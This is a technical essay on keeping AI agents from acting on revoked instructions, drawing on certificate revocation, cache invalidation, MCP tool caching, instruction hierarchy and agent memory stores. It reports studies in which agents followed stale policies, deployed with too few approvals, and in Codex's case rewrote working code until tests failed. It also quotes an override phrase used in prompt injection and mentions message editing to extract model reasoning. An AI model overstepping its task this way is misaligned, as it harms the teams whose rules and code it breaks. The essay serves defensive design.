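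Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of who visited which site, but it could have kept one by accident or been forced to by a government. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Industry rules had made OCSP optional in March 2024 while requiring certificate authorities to publish lists of revoked certificates. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, planned to follow but postponed the change to May 2026 because some users needed more time to stop depending on OCSP (*October 2025*, 2025).

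So the web went back to lists, which browser makers now collect and compress. APNIC calls the result "same-week service in a nanosecond world". That is fair for a list with a nine-day window, but Firefox's 12-hour updates are much faster. They would still be too slow for many agents. An agent that deploys code every ten minutes could make 72 deployments under a revoked rule before the next update arrived. There is also little evidence of how many attacks better revocation prevents. Ristić notes that we rarely hear of attacks that use stolen keys and certificates.

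### Certificate checks outside the browser

Agents often connect to the web without a browser, as when a coding agent downloads a file with the command-line tool curl or installs software through a package manager. According to Ochtman's *Upki*, programs other than browsers do not check revocation when they use HTTPS on Linux. An agent that uses such tools could therefore accept a stolen certificate months after the issuing authority had revoked it. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a shared service for fetching and reading revocation lists. Windows and macOS have such a service, but on Linux, each application has to do this itself.

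The upki project aims to fill the gap with Mozilla's CRLite files. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) describes a test version that fetches the files every two hours and lets curl reject a revoked certificate without any change to curl. One of its components lets developers choose between soft-fail and hard-fail when data is missing or doesn't cover a certificate. The project planned to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10.

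The method also works for other credentials. *Atlas* (2026), a system for authenticating internet-connected devices, has a separate compressed list for each manufacturer. Gateways download the lists and cut off compromised devices without contacting the authority.

### What would work for an agent's instructions

A company could set up a similar system for instructions by giving each one an identifier and a version number and publishing a signed list of the versions it has withdrawn. Each agent's harness would download the list every minute or so and compare it with the identifiers of the instructions in the context before each request. Compression would hardly matter, because at the 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured, 10,000 revocations would take up only 380 kB.

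The company should copy CRLite in keeping the list local, complete and frequently updated. A local check still works when the policy server is down, and it doesn't reveal to an outside tool supplier which tool the agent is about to use. With a complete list, nobody has to decide which revocations are important enough to send, a choice Google tried to make for Chrome. And since the harness can check the age of its list, the company can set different age limits for different actions. The harness might still let an agent answer questions with a day-old list, but it could block deployments once the list was more than ten minutes old.

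Soft-fail would also be less of a problem for agents than it was for browsers, because when the head of engineering replaces the one-reviewer rule, usually nobody is trying to hide the change from the agent. A check that works 99% of the time would catch about 99% of outdated copies, since its failures would be unrelated to whether the rule had changed. Hard-fail is still better for actions that are hard to undo, or where an attacker would gain from keeping the old rule in force.

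The difficulty is recognising a revoked instruction. Every copy of a certificate has the same serial number, and changing the number would invalidate the signature. But an agent may read "one reviewer may approve a deployment" and write "Priya's approval is enough to ship" in its notes. Unless the original instruction's identifier stays attached to the note, the harness can't match the note to an entry on the revocation list and won't block it, even if the list is complete.

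Mozilla can also treat a known certificate's absence from the revoked set as a sign that it hasn't been revoked, because the public logs show which certificates exist. There is no such log of the notes, summaries and plans that agents write. If a note isn't on the company's list, the rule behind it may still be in force, or the company may not know that the note exists. A harness could treat any text without an identifier as unverified, much as a browser recognises when a certificate is outside CRLite's coverage. But a large part of an agent's memory might then be unusable.

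The company's list would also have to link each withdrawn instruction to its replacement. A certificate revocation list doesn't need these links because the browser only has to refuse the connection. Some changes are partial. If the company keeps the old rule for test systems but requires two reviewers for live ones, marking the whole instruction as revoked would be wrong.

Even a perfect match doesn't determine what the harness should do next. A browser can end the connection regardless of what the certificate contains. A harness can likewise block a tool call, but when an instruction has no call to block, the harness can only remove the old text or add a notice that the rule has changed, which the model then has to interpret.

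## Notifying every copy: cache invalidation and tool lists

With expiry dates and published revocation lists, the holder of a copy has to keep fetching updates. Alternatively, whoever changes the original can send an invalidation message to every holder, so that nobody has to fetch anything between changes. When the head of engineering saves the two-reviewer rule, each agent's harness receives a notice within seconds and drops the old rule.

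Most experience with this approach comes from caches, which keep copies of data close to the programs that read it. A large website can't send every read to its main database, so it answers most reads from a cache and tries to correct the cache whenever the database changes.

### Finding the holders

The issuer needs either a record of who holds a copy or a way to message everyone. Valkey's *Client-side caching* describes how Valkey, an in-memory database, offers both. In the default mode, the server records which clients have read each item and notifies only those clients when the item changes. With 10,000 clients reading millions of items, this record would grow too large, so it has a maximum size. When it is full, the server drops an old entry and sends that entry's clients an invalidation message, even though the item hasn't changed. The clients discard an accurate copy because the server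 can no longer notify them if the item changes. In broadcasting mode, the server keeps no record of who has read what. Clients subscribe to a group of items and receive a message about every change in the group, including changes to items they never read.

*Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes a cache that handled over a billion requests a second. A small program on each database read the log of completed changes and broadcast deletion messages to every group of cache servers in the region. Only 4% of these messages found a copy to delete. Facebook could accept this waste because deleting something twice does no harm and engineers could resend lost messages from the log. When web servers sent the messages themselves, a configuration error could misdirect them, and fixing this often meant restarting every cache server.

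Broadcasting would suit a company's policies too, since they rarely change and an unnecessary notice uses almost no resources. The company also wouldn't have to track which agents and subagents have read which policy.

Holders that are offline miss the message. The sender can store it until they return, as Facebook's system did, or the holder can discard all its copies when it loses the connection, as Valkey recommends. But some connections fail without an error, and then the holder can't tell a broken channel from a period with no changes. Valkey advises clients to send regular test messages and empty their cache if no reply comes. *Skybridge* (Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues, 2025) reports that databases at Meta, Facebook's parent company, send a heartbeat (a message that only confirms the channel is working) every half second. An agent on a laptop that was asleep at ten o'clock should likewise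 refetch its rules when the laptop wakes, before it deploys anything.

### The stale-write race

Even when every message arrives, a cache can end up with the old value. It happens like this:

1. A web server looks for an item in the cache, finds nothing, and reads the value 42 from the database.
2. Before it stores 42 in the cache, another server changes the database to 43 and sends the cache a deletion message. The cache has no copy yet, so there is nothing to delete.
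3. The first server stores 42.

The cache now has 42 and the database has 43. No further message is due, so the cache keeps serving 42 until the item changes again or the cache drops it to free up space.

Facebook prevented this with tokens. When a web server finds nothing in the cache, the cache gives it a 64-bit number that is valid for that item only, and the server has to present the number when it stores the value. A deletion message cancels any outstanding token for the item. In the example, the first server's token is void by step 3, so the cache refuses 42, and the next reader gets a new token and fetches 43. (Nishtala and colleagues call these tokens leases, but they are unrelated to the time-limited promises that Gray and Cheriton describe.)

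The tokens also reduced the surge of database reads that can follow a deletion, when many servers try to read the same item at once. Facebook's cache issued at most one token per item every ten seconds and had the other servers retry shortly afterward. For a set of items prone to such surges, this cut the peak load on the database from 17,000 queries a second to 1,300. If a policy server notifies 10,000 agents at once, their refetches could cause a similar surge.

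Version numbers are another defence. If 42 is version 1 and 43 is version 2, the cache can reject 42 when it arrives after 43. But Meta (2022) points out that if the cache drops version 2 to free up space before the delayed 42 arrives, it has nothing to compare 42 with and accepts it. To prevent this, the cache would have to keep the version number for longer than the value.

Meta also describes a bug in which the version number was wrong. A cache read an item just before a database update and its version number just after, so it labelled the old data as the newest version, version 4. An invalidation message should have corrected this, but a temporary error on the cache server triggered a fallback that deleted the item only if its version was lower than 4, so the old data stayed in the cache.

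### How often Meta's caches stay out of date

Meta built a monitoring service called Polaris to find such errors. It receives invalidation messages as if it were a cache server, then queries the real caches to see whether any still return the old value. Over several years, Meta reduced the share of changes to its main cache, TAO, that were not consistent within five minutes from one in a million to one in ten billion.

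Lyerly and colleagues set a limit of two seconds instead, and Meta's main delivery system missed it for about 70 changes in a million. The system guarantees that every message arrives in order, so an overloaded sender can delay updates for many caches. Delays ranged from milliseconds to hours. Meta added a second channel, Skybridge, which reports only which items have changed, not their new values. Skybridge can lose messages as long as it detects the loss, because the cache can then refetch the item to be safe. With both channels, only about 0.2 changes in a million missed the limit, and Skybridge needed only 0.54% as many servers as the cache.

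Notification can be extremely reliable at a company like Meta, which runs both the databases and the caches and has a known identifier for every copy. A company whose agents use outside suppliers' tools controls only one end of the notification channel.

### The same race in an agent's memory

Suppose an agent reads the approval policy at 9:58 while planning a release. At 10:00 the head of engineering replaces the policy, and the harness receives the notice, searches the memory store for notes about reviewers, and finds none. At 10:20 the agent finishes its work and saves a note that one reviewer is enough. The harness has already done its search, so nothing removes the note, and the agent's later sessions load it.

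Facebook's web servers stored a value within milliseconds of reading it, whereas an agent may take hours, so one of Facebook's simpler fixes wouldn't work for agents. When engineers started up a new group of cache servers, those servers refused to store an item for two seconds after deleting it, which was nearly always long enough for delayed messages to arrive. An agent could easily save the old rule long after that pause had ended.

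Tokens would still work if the harness issued one whenever the agent read a policy, required it when the agent saved a note based on that policy, and cancelled it when the policy changed. With version numbers, the memory store would record that the approval policy is now at version 8 and refuse notes based on version 7. It would need to keep this record even when it held no notes about approvals. As Meta's bug shows, the note must also carry the version the agent read. If the harness labels the 10:20 note with the version in force at 10:20, the old rule gets the new number and passes the check.

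Both methods require the harness to identify which policy a note is based on, but the agent writes its notes in free text. To be safe, the harness could link each note to everything the agent has read in the session. A single policy change would then block all the notes from that session, including those on unrelated subjects, until they were checked.

### MCP's caching rules

Before July 2026, MCP tool lists had only change notices; now they also have a time-to-live (TTL). McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed the addition because notices need a long-lived connection, which many clients and servers struggle to support. Even servers whose tools rarely changed needed software for sending notices to keep clients current. Clients also couldn't tell whether a list was likely to change every second or once a day. McCaffrey kept the notices because they take effect immediately.

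Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules, a server must attach two fields to each tool list. The first, ttlMs, is the TTL in milliseconds. A client that received the list at time *t* can treat it as fresh while

now < *t* + ttlMs.

The rules cover the main cases as follows:

| Situation | What the client does |
|---|---|
| The TTL has not run out | Should treat its copy as fresh |
| The TTL is zero or missing | Should treat its copy as stale at once |
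| The TTL has run out | Should refetch the next time it needs the list |
| A change notice arrives before the TTL runs out | Should treat its copy as stale at once |
| A tool call fails unexpectedly | May refetch early |
| The refetch fails | May keep using the old copy |

A notice therefore overrides the TTL. A long TTL doesn't entitle a client to ignore a change it has heard about.

The second field, cacheScope, specifies who can share a copy. If a list is "public", a gateway between many clients and the server can store it and give it to anyone. If it is "private", only requests with the same authorization can reuse it. If a company withdraws one employee's access to the deployment tool but the server has wrongly marked its lists as public, the gateway might give that employee a colleague's list that still includes the tool. The field is "a label, not a lock", according to *Caching hints*,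 part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python software kit.

Clients receive notices only if they request them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a stream, a connection that stays open for messages from the server, and lists the kinds of change it should be notified about. The server replies with a list of the kinds it will send. A client that doesn't compare the two lists could wait for notices the server will never send.

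If the stream breaks, the client loses any notices sent while it was disconnected. *Subscriptions*, in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python kit, describes delivery as "fire-and-forget with no replay", so the client has to open a new stream and refetch its lists. Earlier versions of the protocol had a way to resend messages after a broken connection, but the July 2026 revision removed it and made TTLs compulsory, according to the protocol's list of changes. The protocol now relies less on notices and more on expiry.

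The Python kit is stricter than the rules require. It never uses an expired list after a failed refetch, and it caps every TTL at 24 hours. Servers built with it send a TTL of zero unless the operator sets another value.

The stale-write race can still occur in the kit when several clients share one store of copies. Each client discards a list if a change notice arrives while it is fetching it. This check works much like Facebook's tokens. But another client that never received the notice can put the old list back in the store. The kit's developers accept this because the 24-hour limit eventually removes the old list.

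### Where an old tool description can survive

Suppose a supplier removes a tool called quick_deploy, which needed only one approval. If the supplier runs several copies of its server, the Python kit by default sends notice of the change only to clients connected to the copy that issued it. To reach the others, the supplier has to link the copies through a shared message system. A client that receives the notice drops its cached tool list, but a request it makes at the same moment may still return the old list. If the client then refetches the list through a gateway that missed the notice, the gateway may return the old list from its own cache.

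Some clients also save tool lists to disk. With an optional cache, Anthropic's Claude Code loads the list from an earlier session and connects to the server only when Claude first calls one of the server's tools. A tool that the supplier removed overnight could therefore still be in the context the next morning. The cache is off by default, though Anthropic has been turning it on for some accounts.

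Once the client has the new list, the harness can leave quick_deploy out of the next request to the model. Summaries, saved notes and earlier messages in the context may still mention the tool. If the model calls it anyway, the call should fail, and the error gives the client a reason to refetch the list.

A changed description is more dangerous than a removed tool because no error prompts the client to refetch. Suppose the supplier keeps the deployment tool but changes its description from "call this once a reviewer has approved" to "call this once two reviewers have approved". The tool's name and inputs stay the same, so an agent with the old description can call it after one approval, and the call succeeds.

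### Clients that ignored change notices

Several popular clients ignored the tool-change notices they received. Before the code editor Zed handled them, it kept a server's removed or modified tools in their old state until the user restarted the server, according to *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*.

*tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, a developer's blog post, describes the same fault in Claude Code. The developer's server started with a single set-up tool. When Claude called it, the server added more tools and sent a notice, but the new tools didn't appear until the developer reconnected manually. An update from February 2026 reports that Claude Code fixed this in version 2.1.0 and that two other coding agents, Crush and Opencode, also handle the notices. The developer also submitted a fix for OpenAI's Codex, but OpenAI closed the submission because it accepts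 outside code only by invitation.

*MCP*, a request on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a similar test. The server started with one tool, added a second and sent a notice, but Cursor's command-line version didn't offer the second tool until the session restarted. Nobody in the thread reported a fix. The request says that Claude Code behaved the same way, which conflicts with the blog post's update. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code refreshes a server's tools automatically when it receives a notice. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026) lists a new way to refetch tool lists on demand, in case a notice was lost. So Claude Code now supports the notices, but its developers evidently don't expect every one to arrive.

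In the blog post and the forum request, the users noticed the problem because a new tool was missing. An outdated description leaves nothing visibly missing, so users would probably report it less often even if it were just as common.

### Why notices need a TTL behind them

Supporters of expiry point out that notices can get lost, and engineers who run notification systems mostly agree that copies also need an expiry time, or TTL. Valkey recommends a maximum TTL on every item, even one that would otherwise never expire, to guard against bugs and connection failures. Nishtala and colleagues used short expiry times instead of deletion messages on Facebook's backup cache servers. Lyerly and colleagues object that a TTL makes a cache keep changed data for too long or throw away data that is still good. Throwing away good data is a small problem for a company's policies, since refetching an unchanged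 page of text takes few resources.

Combining the two methods shortens the average exposure much more than the longest. Suppose 10,000 agents have copies with a 24-hour TTL, and one notice in a thousand gets lost. Without notices, the mean exposure would be 12 hours. With them, it falls to about 43 seconds plus the delivery time. But around ten agents still miss the notice, and the last of their copies will expire, on average, almost 22 hours after the change. The exposure window is nearly as long as it would be without notices.

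A company that wants a shorter window has to shorten the TTL or add heartbeats. With a heartbeat every second, for example, a harness could block deployments after ten seconds of silence and refetch the rules once the connection returned. This would limit the window for deployments to about ten seconds for any agent that lost its connection, but any longer network fault would stop the agent from deploying. Heartbeats also wouldn't reveal a single lost notice on a working connection unless the messages carried sequence numbers or each heartbeat included the current rules version.

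## Telling the model that an instruction has changed

A change notice delivers the two-reviewer rule to the harness, but the model still has the old rule in its context, perhaps in both an instruction file and its own notes. The most common practice is to add the new rule to the end of the context and let the model work out what now applies.

This approach needs no identifiers, revocation lists or tokens, because every harness can already add text. A capable model can infer that "Priya's approval is enough to ship" depends on the one-reviewer rule, which a revocation list cannot do. The model can also apply a partial change, such as requiring two reviewers for live systems and one for test systems. The history stays intact, so if someone asks why the 9:30 deployment had a single approval, the agent can explain that the rule changed at ten.

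An instruction doesn't seem to lose its effect as the context grows, either. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave an agent sixteen rules once, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks. In all seven trials the agent followed every rule as its context grew to roughly 140,000 tokens. But nothing in that test contradicted the rules, whereas a correction always conflicts with the text it corrects.

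### Why developers append instead of editing

Deleting the old rule would remove the contradiction. Developers seldom do this mid-session, mainly because of prompt caching, which makes a request cheaper by reusing earlier computation for the part of its opening that hasn't changed. Reuse stops at the first difference because a model's internal results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that a request starts with the tool definitions, then the system instructions, then the conversation. If a developer changes one word of a tool description, the provider has to process the whole request again.

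Suppose a context of 100,000 tokens has the one-reviewer rule near the beginning. At Anthropic's current prices, with the default five-minute cache, the input costs are:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse all 100,000 tokens | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Process and store them again after an early edit | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Add a 100-token correction at the end | $0.0005 | $0.001 |

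A single edit therefore costs an extra 48 cents on Opus 5.5, which is trivial compared with the cost of a bad release. Making the edit for 10,000 running agents would cost about $4,800. The cost becomes serious only if the harness keeps changing the beginning of the context. Over 300 tool calls, reprocessing the text every time costs $150, compared with $6 for reusing it. A harness that checks expiry dates before each request should therefore edit the context only when something has expired.

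Newer Claude models give developers another reason to append corrections rather than edit earlier messages. Claude reasons before it answers, and the harness receives this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which it sends back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now returns an error if anything before a block has changed. Anthropic added this check because people were editing earlier messages to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Developers can have the service drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

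After a revocation, losing the reasoning may be an advantage. If the agent concluded at 9:30 that one approval was enough, the thinking block holds a derived copy of the old rule that nobody at the company can read. Anthropic's advice in its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, is that anyone who removes secrets or injected text from a conversation should also remove every thinking block after the point where that material first appears. The same precaution makes sense for a revoked rule, because appending a correction leaves all the old reasoning in place.

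Editing tool descriptions forces the most reprocessing because they come first in the prompt. Bolin notes that acting on an MCP change notice in the middle of a long conversation can force a lot of it. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a trial feature that avoids this by having the harness append a message that withdraws or redefines a tool from that point on. If a supplier changed its deployment tool's description to require two approvals, the new description could take effect with only the added text to process.

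### How models rank instructions

Developers train models to give some messages priority over others, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI sets out its version in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

1. Root: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI.
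3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests it.
6. No authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

An instruction from a higher level of authority overrides one from a lower level. Within a level, a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. The model should treat text with no authority as information and ignore any instructions in it, unless a higher-level instruction gives it authority. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read.

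OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version includes an updated chain of command, OpenAI's name for this ranking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar".

Because of the hierarchy, a correction's effect depends on how it reaches the model. Suppose an agent loads the one-reviewer rule from CLAUDE.md, and someone then edits the file. If the agent later opens the file with its file-reading tool, the context will contain both versions. The old one arrived as an instruction and the new one as tool output, so the old rule takes precedence. The same problem arises if the agent finds the new policy on the company's website. A correction typed by the user ranks higher than tool output, but it still can't override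 a rule the developer set.

The harness can avoid this by delivering the correction at the same level as the old rule or above it. Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation, and Claude gives it precedence over earlier system messages and the system instructions at the start. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions that arrive with tool output. This could affect many corrections, since an agent mid-task has nearly always just received a tool result. For these models, Anthropic recommends adding a correction typed by the user as ordinary user text after the tool result.

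Harness builders also have to be careful about what they put in system messages. If the harness copies a web page into one, the model will treat the page as instructions from the application's operator, so anyone who can edit the page can change the agent's rules.

### When the instruction file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when an outdated instruction conflicts with current information in tool output. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file. The code in each project consistently followed one set of conventions, and the file prescribed another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages, while every module used `logging`.

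The agents had to add a feature to each project, choosing between conventions four or five times. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so a model's general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the results. Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

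The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency it found. These were the results, with 80 runs in each column:

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex, no sentence | Codex, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
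| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the stale file and only 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code noticed the conflict in all but one run and still mostly followed the file. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were wrong. It followed the file less than half the time only for choices about money and configuration.

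Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the runs. With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4% across both agents, and the rewriting stopped.

Xu and Wu attribute the results to the instruction hierarchy. Claude Code and Codex both deliver the instruction file in a user message, while the code reaches the model as tool output. The added sentence is also an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is now obeying an instruction. Claude Code introduces its instruction files by emphatically telling the model to follow them exactly, but this can't be the main cause, because Codex doesn't do this and followed the file even more often.

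The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, however. Xu and Wu never presented the file as tool output or the code as an instruction, so models may simply prefer a written rule to a pattern they infer from code. Mohammadi and colleagues had already found that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when the standard called for worse code. They left open whether the cause was the standard's authority, its form or the order in which the agent read the two sources. A sentence stating which source takes precedence would probably help, whichever of these was the cause.

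It's also debatable whether the agents were wrong to follow the file. The feature requests didn't indicate which source was newer. A team that has just decided to store money as whole cents might put the new rule in the file first and convert the old code later, and would want agents to follow the file. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date, so the study can't show how much damage the sentence does when the code is wrong and the file is right. In the deployment example, if CLAUDE.md now requires two reviewers but the deployment script still checks for one, an agent that gives precedence to the code may wrongly deploy with one approval.

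Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is still true. Their sentence suits descriptions, but the number of reviewers is a rule, and the agent can't learn from the code what that number should be.

For descriptions, removing the old text may be better than contradicting it. Mohammadi and colleagues compared agents that had a correct standard, no standard, or a standard that called for the worse form. The agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with the wrong one. With no standard, they at least sometimes copied the good code around them. But a restriction such as the reviewer rule still needs a replacement.

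### What a correction should include

If the harness adds only "two reviewers must approve", the model has to guess how this relates to everything else in its context. A fuller correction might read:

> From 10:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, every deployment to a live system needs approval from two reviewers. This replaces the rule in CLAUDE.md that one reviewer may approve a deployment. The head of engineering made this change. If any file, note, summary or plan still relies on the old rule, follow the new one and report where you found the old one.

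Naming the old rule and its location shows the model that the new rule replaces it. Otherwise, the model might treat the two as separate requirements or apply the new one only to some deployments. The correction should also specify its scope, here live systems, so that the model keeps applying the old rule to test systems.

The date matters because the order of the text may not match the order of events. After compaction, or when the harness loads an old note, the one-reviewer rule can appear after its correction. A phrase such as "from now on" no longer shows when a rule began once the agent copies it into a summary. A start time also settles whether the new rule applies to a change that one reviewer approved at 9:30 but the agent has not yet deployed. The new rule covers deployments from ten o'clock, so the change needs a second approval.

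Including the head of engineering's name in the correction helps an auditor, and it helps the model if another manager has issued a conflicting rule. But the correction's rank comes from the level at which the harness delivers the message, not from the name, which anyone could type.

The last sentence serves the same purpose as Xu and Wu's sentence, and it is the only part of the example that their results directly support. It should name the sources it overrides, because a general rule such as "the code wins" would fail here. The request to report conflicts is also useful, because the reports give the company a list of copies to fix. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run that included Xu and Wu's sentence.

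Anthropic also advises developers to word a correction as a description of what has changed, because Claude resists orders that seem to work against the user, such as "ignore what the user said". If the rule changes again, the developer should add another message and leave the earlier one unchanged. Anthropic is also trialling messages that the model receives for only one turn. A harness could use these to restate the current rule after each tool result without filling the context with copies.

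An appended correction lasts only as long as the session, so somebody also has to edit the original file. Xu and Wu cite research on 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after being added. If nobody edits CLAUDE.md, the next morning's session will start with the one-reviewer rule and no correction.

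## Withholding revoked records from the agent's memory

Adding a correction to the context leaves the old rule there too, so the model has to choose between them. Many designers of agent memory think software should instead remove revoked text before the model reads it. An agent that never receives the one-reviewer rule can't follow it, however it ranks its instructions.

A model may use outdated text even when it is told clearly which text is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 74 questions. Each question came with four numbered statements, and the models were told that higher numbers replace lower ones. Given the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5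 and 87.8% for Qwen3, and every error was the outdated answer. The current facts were invented, while the outdated ones often matched common knowledge, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. This probably made the models more likely to use the outdated facts than they would be to use an old company rule.

### How a memory store finds a record

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a typical memory store. Zep is a memory service for agents, built on an engine called Graphiti. It works roughly like this:

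1. The store saves each incoming message, and a language model extracts facts from it, such as "one reviewer may approve a deployment".
2. Another model turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A language model compares the new fact with related ones already in the store. If they contradict each other, the store marks the older fact as invalid from the date the newer one took effect.
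4. When the agent asks a question, the store looks for facts with similar embeddings or matching keywords, ranks them, and returns the best matches as text.

The ranking measures how close a fact is to the question, not whether the fact is still in force. For example, the question "How many reviewers does a deployment need?" is about equally close to the old rule and the new one.

Similarity can't reliably detect updates either. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements on a scale where 1 means identical. Contradictions of the original statement averaged 0.812, and rewordings averaged 0.800. Changing "1800 seconds" to "3600 seconds" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. A store that discards near-duplicates could therefore throw away the correction and keep the old rule.

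### Why stores keep what they have revoked

Stores with soft revocation keep their old records mainly for audits and questions about the past. Graphiti records when each fact started and stopped being true, and when the store added it and marked it invalid. Suppose the reviewer rule changed at 10:00 but the store was not updated until 10:40. An auditor could see that a deployment at 10:20 broke the new rule, and that the agent's memory still had the old rule at the time. Keeping the record also lets an operator undo a mistaken revocation.

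Some memory designs never remove records. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), even the delete command only closes a record by giving it an end date. Software must then check that date at every read to keep closed records from the agent.

### What five memory systems returned

Shen and colleagues tested whether memory systems make this check. They loaded Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the text of the returned records to an agent. In each of nine scenarios, the revoked text permitted a harmful action that the current policy forbade, such as deploying with one approval or sending personal data to outside vendors. Nine models from six vendors ran each scenario ten times.

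Where a system allowed it, the researchers wrote the old record with its revocation already marked. They also ran a version in which the system read about the change in plain prose and had to work out for itself what to revoke. Revocation failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded it.** Given plain prose, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies and marked neither as revoked, in all nine scenarios.
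- **The system recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios but left the mark out of its results, so an application couldn't filter on it.
- **The system showed the mark but returned the record anyway.** Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it when the researchers changed one setting.

Graphiti and the altered mem0 ranked the revoked record first in every scenario, above its replacement. Shen and colleagues think this is because revoked policies tend to be worded more absolutely, and similarity search ranks such wording higher. They wrote the policies themselves, so a company's own documents might rank differently.

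These two systems provided 1,620 trials for each defence:

| Defence | What it does | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent receives whatever the store returns | 43.1% |
| Prompt warning | Tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter | Leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% |

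The warning helped little because the agent received no dates or status marks, so it couldn't tell which policy was superseded. Stronger models did not do consistently better, for the same reason. GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60.0%, but Grok-4-Fast, a small model running without extended reasoning, had the lowest rate at 15.0%. The output filter did only moderately well, even though the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment might not have.

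In the scenario closest to the reviewer example, agents approved the deployment in 77.8% of trials. In the five scenarios where the system prompt also forbade the unsafe action, agents took it in 12.9% of trials overall. The prohibition may not explain the difference, because those scenarios involved different actions, some of which models may refuse anyway.

The comparison between mem0's two settings is the clearest evidence that retrieval causes the problem. By default, mem0 leaves out expired records, and no agent acted unsafely. With mem0 set to return expired records from the same data, agents acted unsafely in 42.1% of trials. Of 81 combinations of scenario and model, 39 went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. However, half of the 1,620 trials used a setting that mem0's users would have to turn on. Users who keep the default and set expiry dates correctly already have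 expired records filtered out.

### When the agent saves its own conclusion

A store-level filter removes the revoked rule but not what an agent has already concluded from it. In a further experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had acted unsafely and saved its decision to the store as an ordinary record. New agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. They chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The saved decision had no revocation mark, so the filter let it through. To catch it, the filter would need a link from the decision back to the revoked rule.

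The problem was smaller when decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, which kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those 43 as superseded. In that setup, with the filter on, later agents acted unsafely in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs. An application that logs every decision its agents make would be closer to the worse case.

Requiring two reviewers to approve an action adds little protection if both are agents reading from the same unfiltered memory. Shen and colleagues had one agent carry out a task and asked another, which never saw the first agent's proposal, what the policy required. When the first agent acted unsafely, the second also chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of cases. Without the first agent's saved decision in the store, the figure was still 81.7%. Filtering every agent's reads reduced it to zero.

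### Filtering without a mark

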